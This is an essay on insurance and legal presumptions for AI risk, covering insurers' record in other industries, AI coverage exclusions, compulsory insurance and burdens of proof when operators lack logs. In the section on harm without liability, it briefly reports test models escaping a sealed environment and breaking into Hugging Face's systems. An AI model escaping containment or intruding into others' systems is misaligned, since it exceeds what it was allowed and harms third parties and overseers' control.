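Malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists were rising in the 1970s. Insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded with the Closed Claims Project, which collects insurers' confidential files on finished claims and looks for common causes. Doctors who adopted the practices it recommended paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

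Insurers probably contributed to this improvement, because they had evidence that no hospital could gather alone. At the old death rate, a hospital that anaesthetised 10,000 patients a year would see about one death a year, too few to reveal a pattern. But a premium discount cannot explain the whole tenfold fall, because the doctors' own society was a partner in the project and better equipment for monitoring patients' oxygen came into use in the same period.

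Nuclear insurers showed they could price a rare disaster with very little data. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. A fleet of 100 reactors would therefore have a serious incident about every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers' estimate was roughly right.

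After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and share data on incidents. A mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, backed the institute and gave discounts to operators that did well. Serious incidents then declined sharply. It is hard to say how much insurance contributed, because the federal regulator also tightened its rules, and operators already had strong reasons to accept inspections, knowing that another meltdown could ruin the whole industry.

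The most direct evidence that insurers improved safety comes from cars. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models and publishes ratings. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from the 2010–2016 model years than in those from 1995–1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the difference to design changes that the institute's rating criteria prompted. They also say that insurers contributed to the 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but the institute only dates from 1959, and seat belts, better roads and drink-driving laws contributed too. The ratings worked mainly because car buyers read them and manufacturers wanted to sell to those buyers. Insurers also lobbied for a law requiring airbags, which suggests they didn't expect premiums alone to be enough.

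Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI, and the least encouraging. Insurers eventually agreed on minimum controls, such as multi-factor authentication, but underwriters had little power to insist on them while cover was cheap. Trout and colleagues think that earlier minimum standards might have limited the ransomware attacks that sharply raised premiums in 2020 and 2021. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied the market's history and concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced shallow requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms.

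Loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, can't settle whether pricing makes operators safer, because raising prices lowers the ratio even if security doesn't improve. If an insurer pays $60 million in claims on $100 million of premiums, its loss ratio is 60%. If it then raises prices by half while its clients and their claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 40%. A fall in cyber loss ratios after the price rises of 2020 and 2021 would be weak evidence of better security. Even perfect pricing would have had a limited effect on security, since businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach.

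In the three more successful industries, insurers pooled what they knew and acted together or through a body the whole industry supported. Cyber insurers mostly competed, and the major carriers did not set up a data-sharing partnership until 2021. This record is better evidence for shared research and common standards than for premium discounts. It suggests that an AI insurer offering 25% off for good governance will probably have little effect on safety if its competitors require nothing.

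### The retreat from AI risk

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI risks instead of pricing them. In January 2026, three standard exclusions for generative AI became available to US insurers. When generative AI is involved, CG 40 47 removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies that cover a company's products and finished work.

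These forms would matter less to the refund company than their breadth suggests, because a wrong refund is a purely financial loss, which general liability insurance doesn't normally cover anyway. Either of the first two could still leave the company without cover for a defamation claim if the agent falsely told a passenger's employer that the passenger was a fraudster. The company should worry more about exclusions in its professional liability policy. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed wording that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a defendant could lose its cover just because the plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint.

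More than 60 groups of insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and state commissioners have approved over 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The filings are good evidence that insurers want the option to exclude AI risks, but approval doesn't require them to use it. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use an exclusion and says it has no current plans to do so. There are no published figures on how many policies contain one, and CSIS notes that no institution has a national picture of what businesses can and cannot insure. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published a table that matches 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Those exclusions don't necessarily leave a business uninsured, since insurers often leave a risk out of one policy because another type of policy covers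 it.

An insurer that excludes AI losses has no reason to ask how a client governs its AI, so it won't offer a lower premium for good governance. A policy that never mentioned AI didn't offer one either. But exclusions are not always bad for safety, because they also remove moral hazard. If the refund company has to pay for its agent's mistakes, knows about them and can afford them, it has good reason to buy the $5,000 filter. The main loss is the chance that an insurer would have taught the company something or demanded more of it.

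An exclusion, like any refusal to insure, puts pressure on an operator only if the operator needs cover to do business and can get it elsewhere by improving. Nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to carry liability insurance, so when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude in 2012, Iran's exports collapsed. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, and major construction projects stopped because their loans required that cover. CSIS concludes from cases like the tankers that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. This is true if someone checks for insurance. A bank or a large customer could check that an AI operator is insured, and so send the refund company to a specialist insurer that tests agents. But an online shop can switch on a refund agent without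 proving to anyone that it is insured.

### Correlated loss and harm without liability

Insurance works best when clients' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the refund company and collects $90,000 from each, or $90 million a year. If each has a 15% chance of a $400,000 incident in a year, the insurer expects about 150 incidents and will rarely see more than 175, which would cost $70 million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty model update causes an incident at every client. That risk adds only $4,000 to each client's expected annual losses, but such an update would leave the insurer owing $400 million at once, more than four years of premiums.

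Discounts for careful clients wouldn't prevent such a fault. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model, at least for now. That protects the insurer but gives the model's developer, which could do most to prevent the fault, no extra reason to do so. Contracts often protect the developer too. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the refund company pays $50,000 a year for a model on those terms, it can recover at most $50,000 of a $400,000 loss from the developer.

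Developers also face liability far larger than the insurance they can buy. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

Liability insurance also gives insurers no reason to prevent harm that nobody can successfully sue over, such as the passengers' £20 losses. In a more serious case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and, CSIS says, little explicit leverage. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, but OpenAI did not agree. If a developer is unlikely to have to pay for such a break-in, its insurer has little reason to demand better containment.

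### Damage larger than the operator's assets

Liability also gives an operator less reason to prevent damage it could not pay for. Suppose a company with $2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the company can lose only its $2 million, so its expected loss is $20,000. A $30,000 safeguard would halve the chance of the accident. It would prevent $50,000 of expected harm but save the company only $10,000, so a company that cares only about profit wouldn't buy it.

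Such a company won't choose to insure itself fully either. With a 20% margin, cover for the whole $10 million would cost $125,000 a year, while the company's own expected losses are only $20,000. If the law made it buy the cover, however, it would make sense to spend $30,000 on the safeguard, which would halve the premium to $62,500.

The law must require enough cover to make the safeguard worth buying. If it required only $1 million, the safeguard would save the company $6,250 on the premium and $10,000 on the losses it would still bear itself, which together are less than the safeguard costs. In this example the law would have to require at least $3.2 million. The insurer must also be able to check that the safeguard is in place. If it can't, the company pays a $125,000 premium with or without the safeguard, and because its own $2 million is now protected, it has even less reason to be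 careful than it had without insurance.

Evidence from environmental law supports compulsory insurance. Trout cites strong evidence that firms take too little care when they can't pay for the damage they might cause, including a 2019 study of drilling companies by the economist Judson Boomhower, which found that compulsory insurance improved outcomes. The law could instead require firms to hold more assets. According to Trout, economic theory tends to favour an asset requirement when a firm mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance when the firm mainly controls the size of the damage. The safeguard in the example reduces the chance of an accident, which favours an asset requirement, but a company with $2 million can't easily set aside another $8 million.

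Trout proposes a narrow mandate for AI that would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, but not against routine losses. It would also bar developers from relying on a pure captive, an insurer that a company owns and uses to cover only itself. The owner bears a captive's losses, so a captive adds neither outside money nor an independent check. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives.

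If no insurer will sell the required cover, a mandate amounts to a ban. If only a few will, those insurers could decide who may develop AI, though they are not accountable to the public and need only consider their own losses. Politicians might also treat the mandate as a substitute for direct regulation. These objections are weaker against Trout's narrow mandate than against one covering every business with a chatbot, because a regulator can closely supervise a small number of policies. Trout's employer, AIUC, would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

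### Sharing data and the largest losses

CSIS makes four proposals to make AI easier to insure: a national incident database, a working group of state and federal officials on exclusions, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, and government licences for private organisations that verify AI systems. The licensing proposal would help underwriters understand the systems they are insuring. It would also benefit Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea and sponsored the research.

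The database has the widest support. Trout and colleagues want one, and Schwarcz and Wolff would make regulators collect standardised incident data, although they doubt that insurance can regulate AI. CSIS would model it on NASA's reporting system for American aviation, in which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses in return for confidentiality and some protection from penalties. Companies would report ordinary AI incidents voluntarily, but the law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

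An incident database would be of limited use for pricing, because insurers need to know how often agents fail per conversation, and a count of incidents doesn't show how many conversations went well. Trout and colleagues warn that agents often fail silently by giving plausible but wrong answers, so operators can't report every failure. Insurers also have a commercial reason to withhold their best data, because an insurer can earn more if it prices a new risk better than its rivals do. Still, a database could reveal common causes of failure, which is how the Closed Claims Project made anaesthesia safer.

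The working group would set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's did something similar for cyber risk from 2019. CSIS accepts that some insurers would respond by excluding AI. Even so, companies that had wrongly believed they were covered would learn that they weren't and could look for a specialist policy.

Trout and colleagues suggest that leading AI developers could form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. Each member would pay for the others' accidents and so would want to inspect the other members. If the mutual were the only insurer for these risks, members couldn't escape its demands by switching to a cheaper insurer. But there are few leading developers, so each would bear a large share of any loss. If five shared a $10 billion loss equally, each would owe $2 billion. They also compete far more directly than nuclear operators, most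 of which supplied electricity to separate regions, so they may refuse to show rivals how their models work. A mutual would need inspectors independent of its members, and antitrust law may limit what the members can agree on.

Losses too large for any private insurer would fall to government. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an American nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays the next $13 billion or so, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond that. The industry therefore loses a great deal of its own money before taxpayers lose any. CSIS prefers this model to the federal terrorism insurance programme, which Trout and colleagues describe as a straight subsidy that appears to have encouraged moral hazard.

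Copying the nuclear scheme would be difficult. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places, and an accident at one is easy to recognize. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies, and the law would have to define when those losses counted as one catastrophe. Unclear wording could keep victims waiting for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack, and they did not settle until January 2024.

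Abraham and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, think that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is likely to develop. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That is too optimistic, because a promise to cover the worst losses can make developers and insurers less careful even if nobody ever claims on it. But many companies may already expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. If it commits in advance, it can at least charge for the protection and require security measures in return.

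## When missing evidence justifies a presumption against the operator

Whether an operator or its insurer pays for a mistake depends on what the injured person can prove. A passenger who sues over a lost refund has to show what the refund agent did, but the company holds the logs. If she loses because the logs are missing, the company is better off without them. A presumption against the company when logs are missing removes that advantage, and so supplies L, the liability term in the operator's decision rule.

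### The two burdens of proof

A party with the burden of producing evidence must offer enough for a court to consider the point. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the court is still undecided after hearing both sides. In a civil case the claimant normally starts with both burdens and has to show that her account is more likely true than not.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied a proposed law on AI liability, explains that a victim bringing a fault-based claim usually has to prove damage, fault, and a causal link between them. The Commission warned that the opacity and autonomous behaviour of some AI systems can make this prohibitively difficult. Suppose a passenger says the refund agent promised her £150 and the company never paid. She can prove that she bought a ticket and received no refund, but without a record of the conversation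 she will struggle to prove the promise.

A court can shift the burden of producing evidence or the burden of persuasion to the company. If only the first shifts, the company must offer some evidence, but the passenger still loses if the court can't decide whom to believe. If the burden of persuasion also shifts, the company loses in that situation. The choice matters most when records are missing, because a court is then most likely to be undecided.

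The law can respond to the missing log in four ways.

| Rule | What the court does | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | May conclude that the log would have hurt the company, and weighs this with the other evidence | Give an innocent explanation or offer other evidence |
| Rebuttable presumption | Must treat the promise as proved until the company shows otherwise | Show that the agent made no such promise |
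| Conclusive presumption | Must treat the promise as proved, whatever the company shows | Argue only that the presumption doesn't apply |
| Strict liability | Does not ask whether anyone was at fault | Argue that the agent did not cause the loss |

An adverse inference leaves the judge free to decide how much a gap in the evidence matters, so a company can't easily predict how a missing log will affect a case. A rebuttable presumption is more predictable. Conclusive presumptions and strict liability can lead to the same payment, but a conclusive presumption of fault also labels the company careless, which may matter to future customers. Neither lets a company escape liability by showing that it took care. Strict liability still gives the company a reason to prevent accidents, but an audit report is no defence. A rule meant to make operators produce evidence therefore has to let good evidence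 change the result.

### Withheld, destroyed, never created or uninformative

How strong an inference a court should draw from missing evidence depends on why it is missing. Withheld evidence usually supports the strongest inference, because a company that has a log and refuses to produce it probably knows what it contains and would rather the court not see it.

If the company has destroyed the log, what a court can do depends partly on why. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) applies to lost electronic records if a party should have kept them because a lawsuit was under way or expected, failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing log. The judge can presume that the lost information was unfavourable only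 if the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

The committee that drafted the rule explained this limit by reasoning that information lost through carelessness could have helped either side, so its absence doesn't show that it was damaging (e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reprints the committee's notes). *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature, says that several federal appeals courts had previously allowed adverse inferences for negligence, and that the rule leaves their approach to physical evidence unchanged.

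Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to a company that never switched on logging, because the company has lost no evidence. That company is safer under the rule than one that kept its logs for a year and then deleted them to thwart a lawsuit. A company is generally responsible for evidence it never created only if the law required it to create that evidence.

Evidence can also exist but be uninformative. CLM, a trade magazine, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. The manufacturer's engineers can reconstruct what the car did from its logs, but can't explain why its neural network produced that behavior. A court should treat such logs differently from one that contains only "claim processed", because the company that kept the sparse log could easily have recorded more, while the car's manufacturer may have recorded everything it knew how to.

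### A missing jewel, unpaid minutes and unexplained pay

Courts dealt with missing evidence long before computers. In the King's Bench case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it, and the master offered the boy three halfpence. The boy refused and got back the socket without the stones.

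The boy sued, but without the jewel nobody could say what it was worth. Jewellers testified to the value of the finest jewel that would fit the socket. The chief justice told the jury to use that value unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest quality (Legal Action Group, *Desert island judgments*).

The court presumed only the jewel's value, and the socket limited that value because the jury could not award the price of a jewel too large to fit. The ticket price could similarly limit a claim against the refund company. A court could presume that the agent promised the passenger her full fare, but not that it promised her £5,000.

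*Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946) concerned missing records of working time. The pottery credited some workers with up to 56 minutes a day less than the time between their clock punches, and the punches did not show how much of that time they had worked. Federal law required employers to keep records of hours. The US Supreme Court held that a worker must prove that he did some unpaid work and give enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of how much. The employer can then rebut the estimate by proving the precise amount or showing that the estimate is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court can award approximate damages, and an employer without the required records can't object that the damages are imprecise.

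Congress later changed other parts of the law on working time, but courts still use this rule. In *Department of Labor v. Five Star Automatic Fire Protection* (2021), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied it to a sprinkler company in El Paso whose timesheets gave daily hours but no start or finish times. Six former employees testified that their supervisor made them arrive at least 15 minutes before their paid shift. Foremen also drove company trucks back after the shift without pay. A government investigator used this evidence to estimate the unpaid time of all 53 construction employees. The company's president responded with a chart he had made from memory, but the trial court found it unreliable. The company owed $121,687 in back wages and the same amount in damages.

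The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Danfoss* (1989) concerned a pay system that employees could not understand. Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and length of service. Employees knew only their total pay. Their union's first claim of sex discrimination failed because it compared too few workers. The union then produced figures for 157 workers showing that men earned 6.85% more than women on average.

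The Court ruled that if a pay system is totally opaque, and women show that they earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. To do this, the employer has to explain how it applied its criteria, which makes the system transparent. It could justify a supplement for training, for example, by showing that the training mattered for the employee's particular tasks. A supplement for length of service needed no special justification, because longer service generally brings more experience.

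The court in *Danfoss* went further than those in *Armory* and *Mt. Clemens* by presuming the wrong itself once the women had produced statistics. In the other two cases, the claimants had to prove the wrong, and the court presumed only the amount. The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive goes further still by requiring an employer that has not met certain transparency duties to prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker has no statistics. The employer avoids this burden if it proves that its breach was minor and clearly unintentional. The directive took effect on June 6, 2023 (Mignano, 2024), and gave member states three years to adopt it into national law.

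### How much a missing record reveals

One justification for a presumption is that it is probably true. Suppose 1,000 operators face similar claims and 200 were at fault. Records are missing for 60% of the operators at fault and 10% of the careful ones. That makes 120 operators at fault and 80 careful ones without records, so an operator without records is 60% likely to have been at fault, which is enough for a civil claimant to win.

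Now suppose that 40% of careful operators also lack records, perhaps because their software deletes old logs automatically. Then 320 careful operators have no records, along with the 120 who were at fault. A court that presumed fault from missing records would be right in only 27% of those 440 cases.

The general rule is:

odds of fault when records are missing = prior odds of fault × (share of faulty operators without records ÷ share of careful operators without records)

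A prior of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so missing records make fault more likely than not only if faulty operators are more than four times as likely as careful ones to lack records. They are six times as likely in the first example and only 1.5 times as likely in the second. The committee behind Rule 37(e) in effect assumed that this ratio is close to 1 when a party loses records through carelessness. That assumption may be slightly too generous, because a company that is careless with its logs may also be careless with its tests.

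The claimant's own evidence can make up for a low ratio. If that evidence has already raised the chance of fault to 50%, a ratio of 1.5 raises it to 60%. This is a good reason to ask claimants for some evidence first, as the courts did in all three cases.

These percentages are invented, and a judge will rarely have real ones for AI operators. Industry practice can be a rough guide. A missing six-month-old log is suspicious if nearly every careful company keeps its agent's logs for a year, but it is very weak evidence against the operator if hardly any company keeps them.

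### Making concealment unprofitable

A presumption can also be worthwhile when it is often wrong at first, because it gives operators a reason to keep evidence. Suppose 20 shops a year each claim £10,000 from the refund company for payments its agent made to fraudsters, and four of the claims are valid. With good logs, the company pays the four valid claims, or £40,000. If it has no logs and the shops have to prove their claims, assume that none succeeds and the company pays nothing. Logging therefore costs the company £40,000 a year in liability, plus storage.

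If courts presume that every claim is valid when the required logs are missing, a company without logs pays all 20 claims, a total of £200,000. Logging now saves it £160,000 a year, which raises L from −£40,000 to +£160,000. Companies that can keep logs for less than £160,000 a year will do so, and courts will seldom need the presumption.

The company may also be tempted to hide a log after reading it. Let H be what the company would pay if it produced the log, M what it pays if it hides the log and a court applies the presumption, and d the chance that the court finds out. If the company pays nothing when it escapes detection, hiding the log costs d × M on average. Hiding it stops paying only if

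M ≥ H ÷ d

Suppose disclosing the log would cost the company £100,000, and the court has a 50% chance of learning that the company hid it. If the court presumes a loss of £100,000, hiding the log costs only £50,000 on average, so the company gains by hiding it. The presumed loss would have to be at least £200,000 to remove that advantage. *Armory* has the same weakness. By assuming the finest jewel, the court took away the profit from hiding an ordinary one, but a goldsmith who stole a fine jewel would still gain if half his victims never sued.

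If the law requires a log and the company never made one, the failure is easy to detect because the company has nothing to show when a claimant asks for it, so the presumption hardly needs an extra penalty. A claimant may never learn about a damning test report, however, and companies in other industries have suppressed such reports. Deterring suppression takes a penalty larger than the loss itself. That is reasonable for deliberate concealment but not for a file that a company lost by accident.

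Neither example supports a presumption against an operator that could not have kept the evidence. The presumption would make the operator pay without giving it a useful incentive.

### When a presumption would be unfair

Some records are technically impossible to produce. Even with complete logs, nobody can reliably explain why the refund agent's model accepted a particular fraudster's claim. If a court presumes fault until the company explains the model's reasoning, the company can't rebut the presumption in practice.

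The company's decision to use and profit from an agent it can't explain is a reasonable argument for strict liability, which, according to the European Commission, usually rests on the benefit that a person draws from exposing the public to a risk. It doesn't show that the company was careless. *Danfoss* doesn't support requiring an explanation that the company can't give, since Danfoss had applied its own pay criteria and could be expected to explain them. A fair presumption would cover only records that the operator could have made, and the operator could offer a good substitute. For example, the company could run the same claim through the same version of its agent 100 times and show how often the agent paid it. If the developer has since retired that version, the company should be able to rely on tests from before the dispute.

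Small operators have fewer staff and less legal advice. Five Star was a small firm run by a married couple, and the court made no allowance for its size. But writing down start and finish times costs almost nothing, while evidence about AI can cost far more. Under Rule 37(e), judges should consider a party's resources and its experience of litigation, and accept a cheaper way of preserving information if it is substantially as effective. On the same reasoning, a court could expect a five-person company to keep its agent's conversations but not to commission a £30,000 audit. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a passenger loses just as much when the agent belongs to a small company.

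Hindsight can also mislead judges, because once a dispute has started, the one record that would settle it looks like something any careful company would have kept. The committee's notes warn against this, and Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to information that a party lost before it had a duty to keep it. The Fifth Circuit was less forgiving. When Five Star complained that nobody had explained what adequate records looked like, the court replied that the question was whether the records let employees prove their unpaid hours, not whether they met a particular standard. That test is tolerable for wages because every employer knows what an hour of work is, but it would be harsh on a company that has to guess which of many possible measurements of its agent a judge will want years later. The Pay Transparency Directive is fairer because it specifies which duties shift the burden of proof if an employer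 neglects them.

Companies that can't tell which records matter may keep everything. The committee's notes say that before 2015, differing standards among the federal courts led litigants to spend too much effort and money preserving information, for fear of severe sanctions. The concern was realistic, since Scheindlin, who was a federal judge, and Orr describe the adverse inference as perhaps the most common remedy in those courts for lost evidence. A company that sees a 2% chance that a missing file will cost it £200,000 has reason to spend up to £4,000 keeping that file, even if nobody is likely to read it. A short list of required records, each with a retention period, would limit this waste.

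A retention period also protects privacy. Passengers may tell the refund agent about an illness or a funeral to explain why they missed a train, and years of such conversations would be valuable to a blackmailer. If the company deletes them on a published schedule, a court should not hold the deletion against the company unless it had reason to expect a claim. US judges already consider the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system when they decide whether a party took reasonable steps to preserve evidence. Privacy is a weaker excuse for withholding a log that still exists, because a court can restrict who sees it. The Pay Transparency Directive lets courts order employers to disclose confidential evidence, and requires that courts have effective ways to protect it.

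A presumption is hardest to justify when a regulator uses it to punish the operator. In a compensation claim, either the passenger or the operator has to bear the loss, and a mistake against either is about equally bad. Punishing an innocent operator is worse than failing to punish a guilty one, which is why criminal courts require stronger proof. In the example where missing records made fault 60% likely, if a regulator fined all 200 operators without records for causing harm, it would punish 80 careful operators along with 120 faulty ones.

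The Pay Transparency Directive's rules on shifting the burden of proof do not apply in criminal proceedings unless national law provides otherwise. Punitive fines from a regulator raise much the same problem of punishing a company on a presumption, even outside a criminal court. The regulator would do better to fine the company for failing to keep required records, which it can prove directly. Passengers can still use the presumption when they claim compensation.

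### A presumption of AI malfunction

Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose that American judges adopt a rebuttable presumption that an advanced AI system is flawed or biased if it is opaque and makes or informs consequential decisions about individuals. The system's developer or vendor could rebut the presumption. Hiller and Sewell argue that the duty to explain a decision should fall on those best able to explain it, and that companies should not be able to avoid review through opacity they designed themselves.

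Hiller and Sewell would extend their presumption of malfunction to employment discrimination, as a rebuttable presumption of disparate impact. In a US disparate-impact case, a claimant argues that a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains that the claimant must first identify the practice and show that it has a statistically significant effect. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and necessary for its business. The claimant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. But a rejected applicant rarely knows how hiring software treated everyone else, so she may struggle to get past the first step.

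Private claimants need more help now that federal agencies are doing less. The agency that enforces US employment discrimination law withdrew its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025, and an executive order in April told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang (2026) describes how Workday has used the withdrawal to defend itself against a lawsuit over its hiring software, brought by a job applicant named Mobley. If judges based a presumption on their own precedents, a change in agency policy would not remove it, though a higher court or Congress could still reject it.

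Opacity alone is weak evidence that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose hiring software rejects 100 qualified applicants, 10 of them because of a malfunction. A presumption that any given rejection was a malfunction would be wrong 90% of the time. But people with a real grievance are more likely to sue. If half of those 10 sue, along with 5% of the other 90, the presumption would be right for about 53% of claims. It would be wrong for most claims if it attracted many more weak ones.

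The proposal also differs from the older cases because its presumption depends on the type of system, not on a failure to keep or produce records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, ties one of its presumptions to a defendant's failure to disclose evidence. Under Hiller and Sewell's conditions, a developer with thorough tests and complete logs starts in the same position as one with neither. Whether their presumption would encourage assurance therefore depends on what judges accept as a rebuttal. If judges accept only a full explanation of the model's reasoning, few developers could provide one, and testing would not help them in court. If judges can accept independent tests on comparable applicants together with the log of the disputed decision, developers have a good reason to pay for both.

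## Presumptions in current product liability and AI law

From December 9, 2026, courts in the EU should presume that an AI product is defective if its manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence about it. This rule comes from the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. Under both laws, manufacturers must compensate people injured by their defective products, even if nobody was careless. The new Directive expressly counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, add that a company providing an AI system is a manufacturer (Council of the European Union, 2024).

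### Who can sue, and over what

Only individuals have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid for a victim's treatment can sue if it has taken over the victim's claim. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the owner used it only for work, and loss of data not used professionally.

Under the Directive's recitals, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A passenger cheated of €150 by a refund agent, or an applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software, would therefore have to rely on other laws.

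A victim can sue both the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component, so the developer of a language model may be liable alongside the company that built a product around it. Contract terms cannot limit what either owes the victim. OpenAI's cap on its liability to business customers, for example, would not bind a person its model injured. A business that only uses someone else's AI is generally not liable under the Directive. It becomes liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the product, or if it substantially modifies it and then puts it into use.

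The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The 1985 law still governs older products. Under the recitals, a product counts as newly available when a software update substantially modifies it, so such an update could bring an older AI system under the new rules.

EU countries have until December 9 to write the Directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third had published draft bills by June. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Austria had not published a draft. More countries may have acted since then. If a country misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can,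 but they can't rewrite that law, so the new presumptions will probably take effect at different times in different countries.

### From a plausible claim to a presumed defect

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses a phone app that recommends insulin doses. One evening it recommends far too much, and she ends up in hospital. The company that makes and runs the app says it worked normally. She starts with the burden of proving that the app was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

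Article 9 helps her get evidence from the company. She must first make her claim plausible with facts and evidence, such as hospital records and her account of what the app told her. The Directive does not define "plausible", but the standard must be lower than proof, or she would need the company's evidence to ask for it.

If she meets that standard and asks for disclosure, the court must require the company to disclose relevant evidence that is "at the defendant's disposal". The court can demand only what is necessary and proportionate, so she could reasonably ask for tests of the version she used and for complaints about similar overdoses, but not for every document the company has. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets and can make the company present technical evidence in a form she can understand. According to the recitals, the company may also have to create new documents by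 compiling evidence it already holds.

The company can also ask for her evidence, such as the readings from her glucose meter. But the Directive creates a presumption only when the company fails to disclose, and it leaves any other penalties for disobeying a disclosure order to national law.

Article 10 then sets out five ways to a presumption.

| What triggers it | What the court presumes | Example |
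|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The company keeps back its test results |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage | Defect | The app lacks a safeguard that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use causes the damage | Defect | The app recommends a hundred times her usual dose |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Her blood sugar collapses after the app recommends too much insulin |
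| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can explain the model's advice, but her meter readings suggest that it was wrong |

A claimant may be able to combine the two presumptions. If the company hides its test results, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court can then probably also presume that the defect caused the overdose, because an overdose is the typical result of bad advice on doses.

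The rule on excessive difficulty matters most for AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a reason a case may be too complex for a claimant to prove in the ordinary way. She must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI works. She still has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely.

How much the presumption helps a claimant depends on the country's standard of proof. German courts normally require a high degree of certainty, so a claimant whose evidence made a defect 60% likely would usually lose without the presumption. If a court accepted 60% as "likely", the presumption would let her win unless the company rebutted it. In Ireland, a civil claimant ordinarily has to show only that her account is more likely true than not, so the same evidence might already be enough.

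The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It could run her readings through the version of the app she used and show that the app recommends a safe dose, or produce a log showing that the app recommended one that evening. Proof that the company was careful would not help, because liability does not depend on fault. A certificate for good risk management is therefore much less useful to the company than test results for the version she used.

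A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, so a company gains nothing by refusing to test.

### An injury without logs

Now suppose the app's maker never recorded what the app recommended. When the court orders it to disclose the log, it truthfully replies that there isn't one. The presumption for failing to disclose almost certainly does not apply, because the company can't have at its disposal a log it never made. The duty to compile new documents doesn't help either, since it only covers compiling them from evidence that already exists.

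A company that hid a damaging log would face a presumption of defect, but a company that recorded nothing would not. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure leaves the same gap. A company that deleted its log is a harder case, because it once had the evidence. The Directive doesn't specify whether deletion counts as a failure to disclose.

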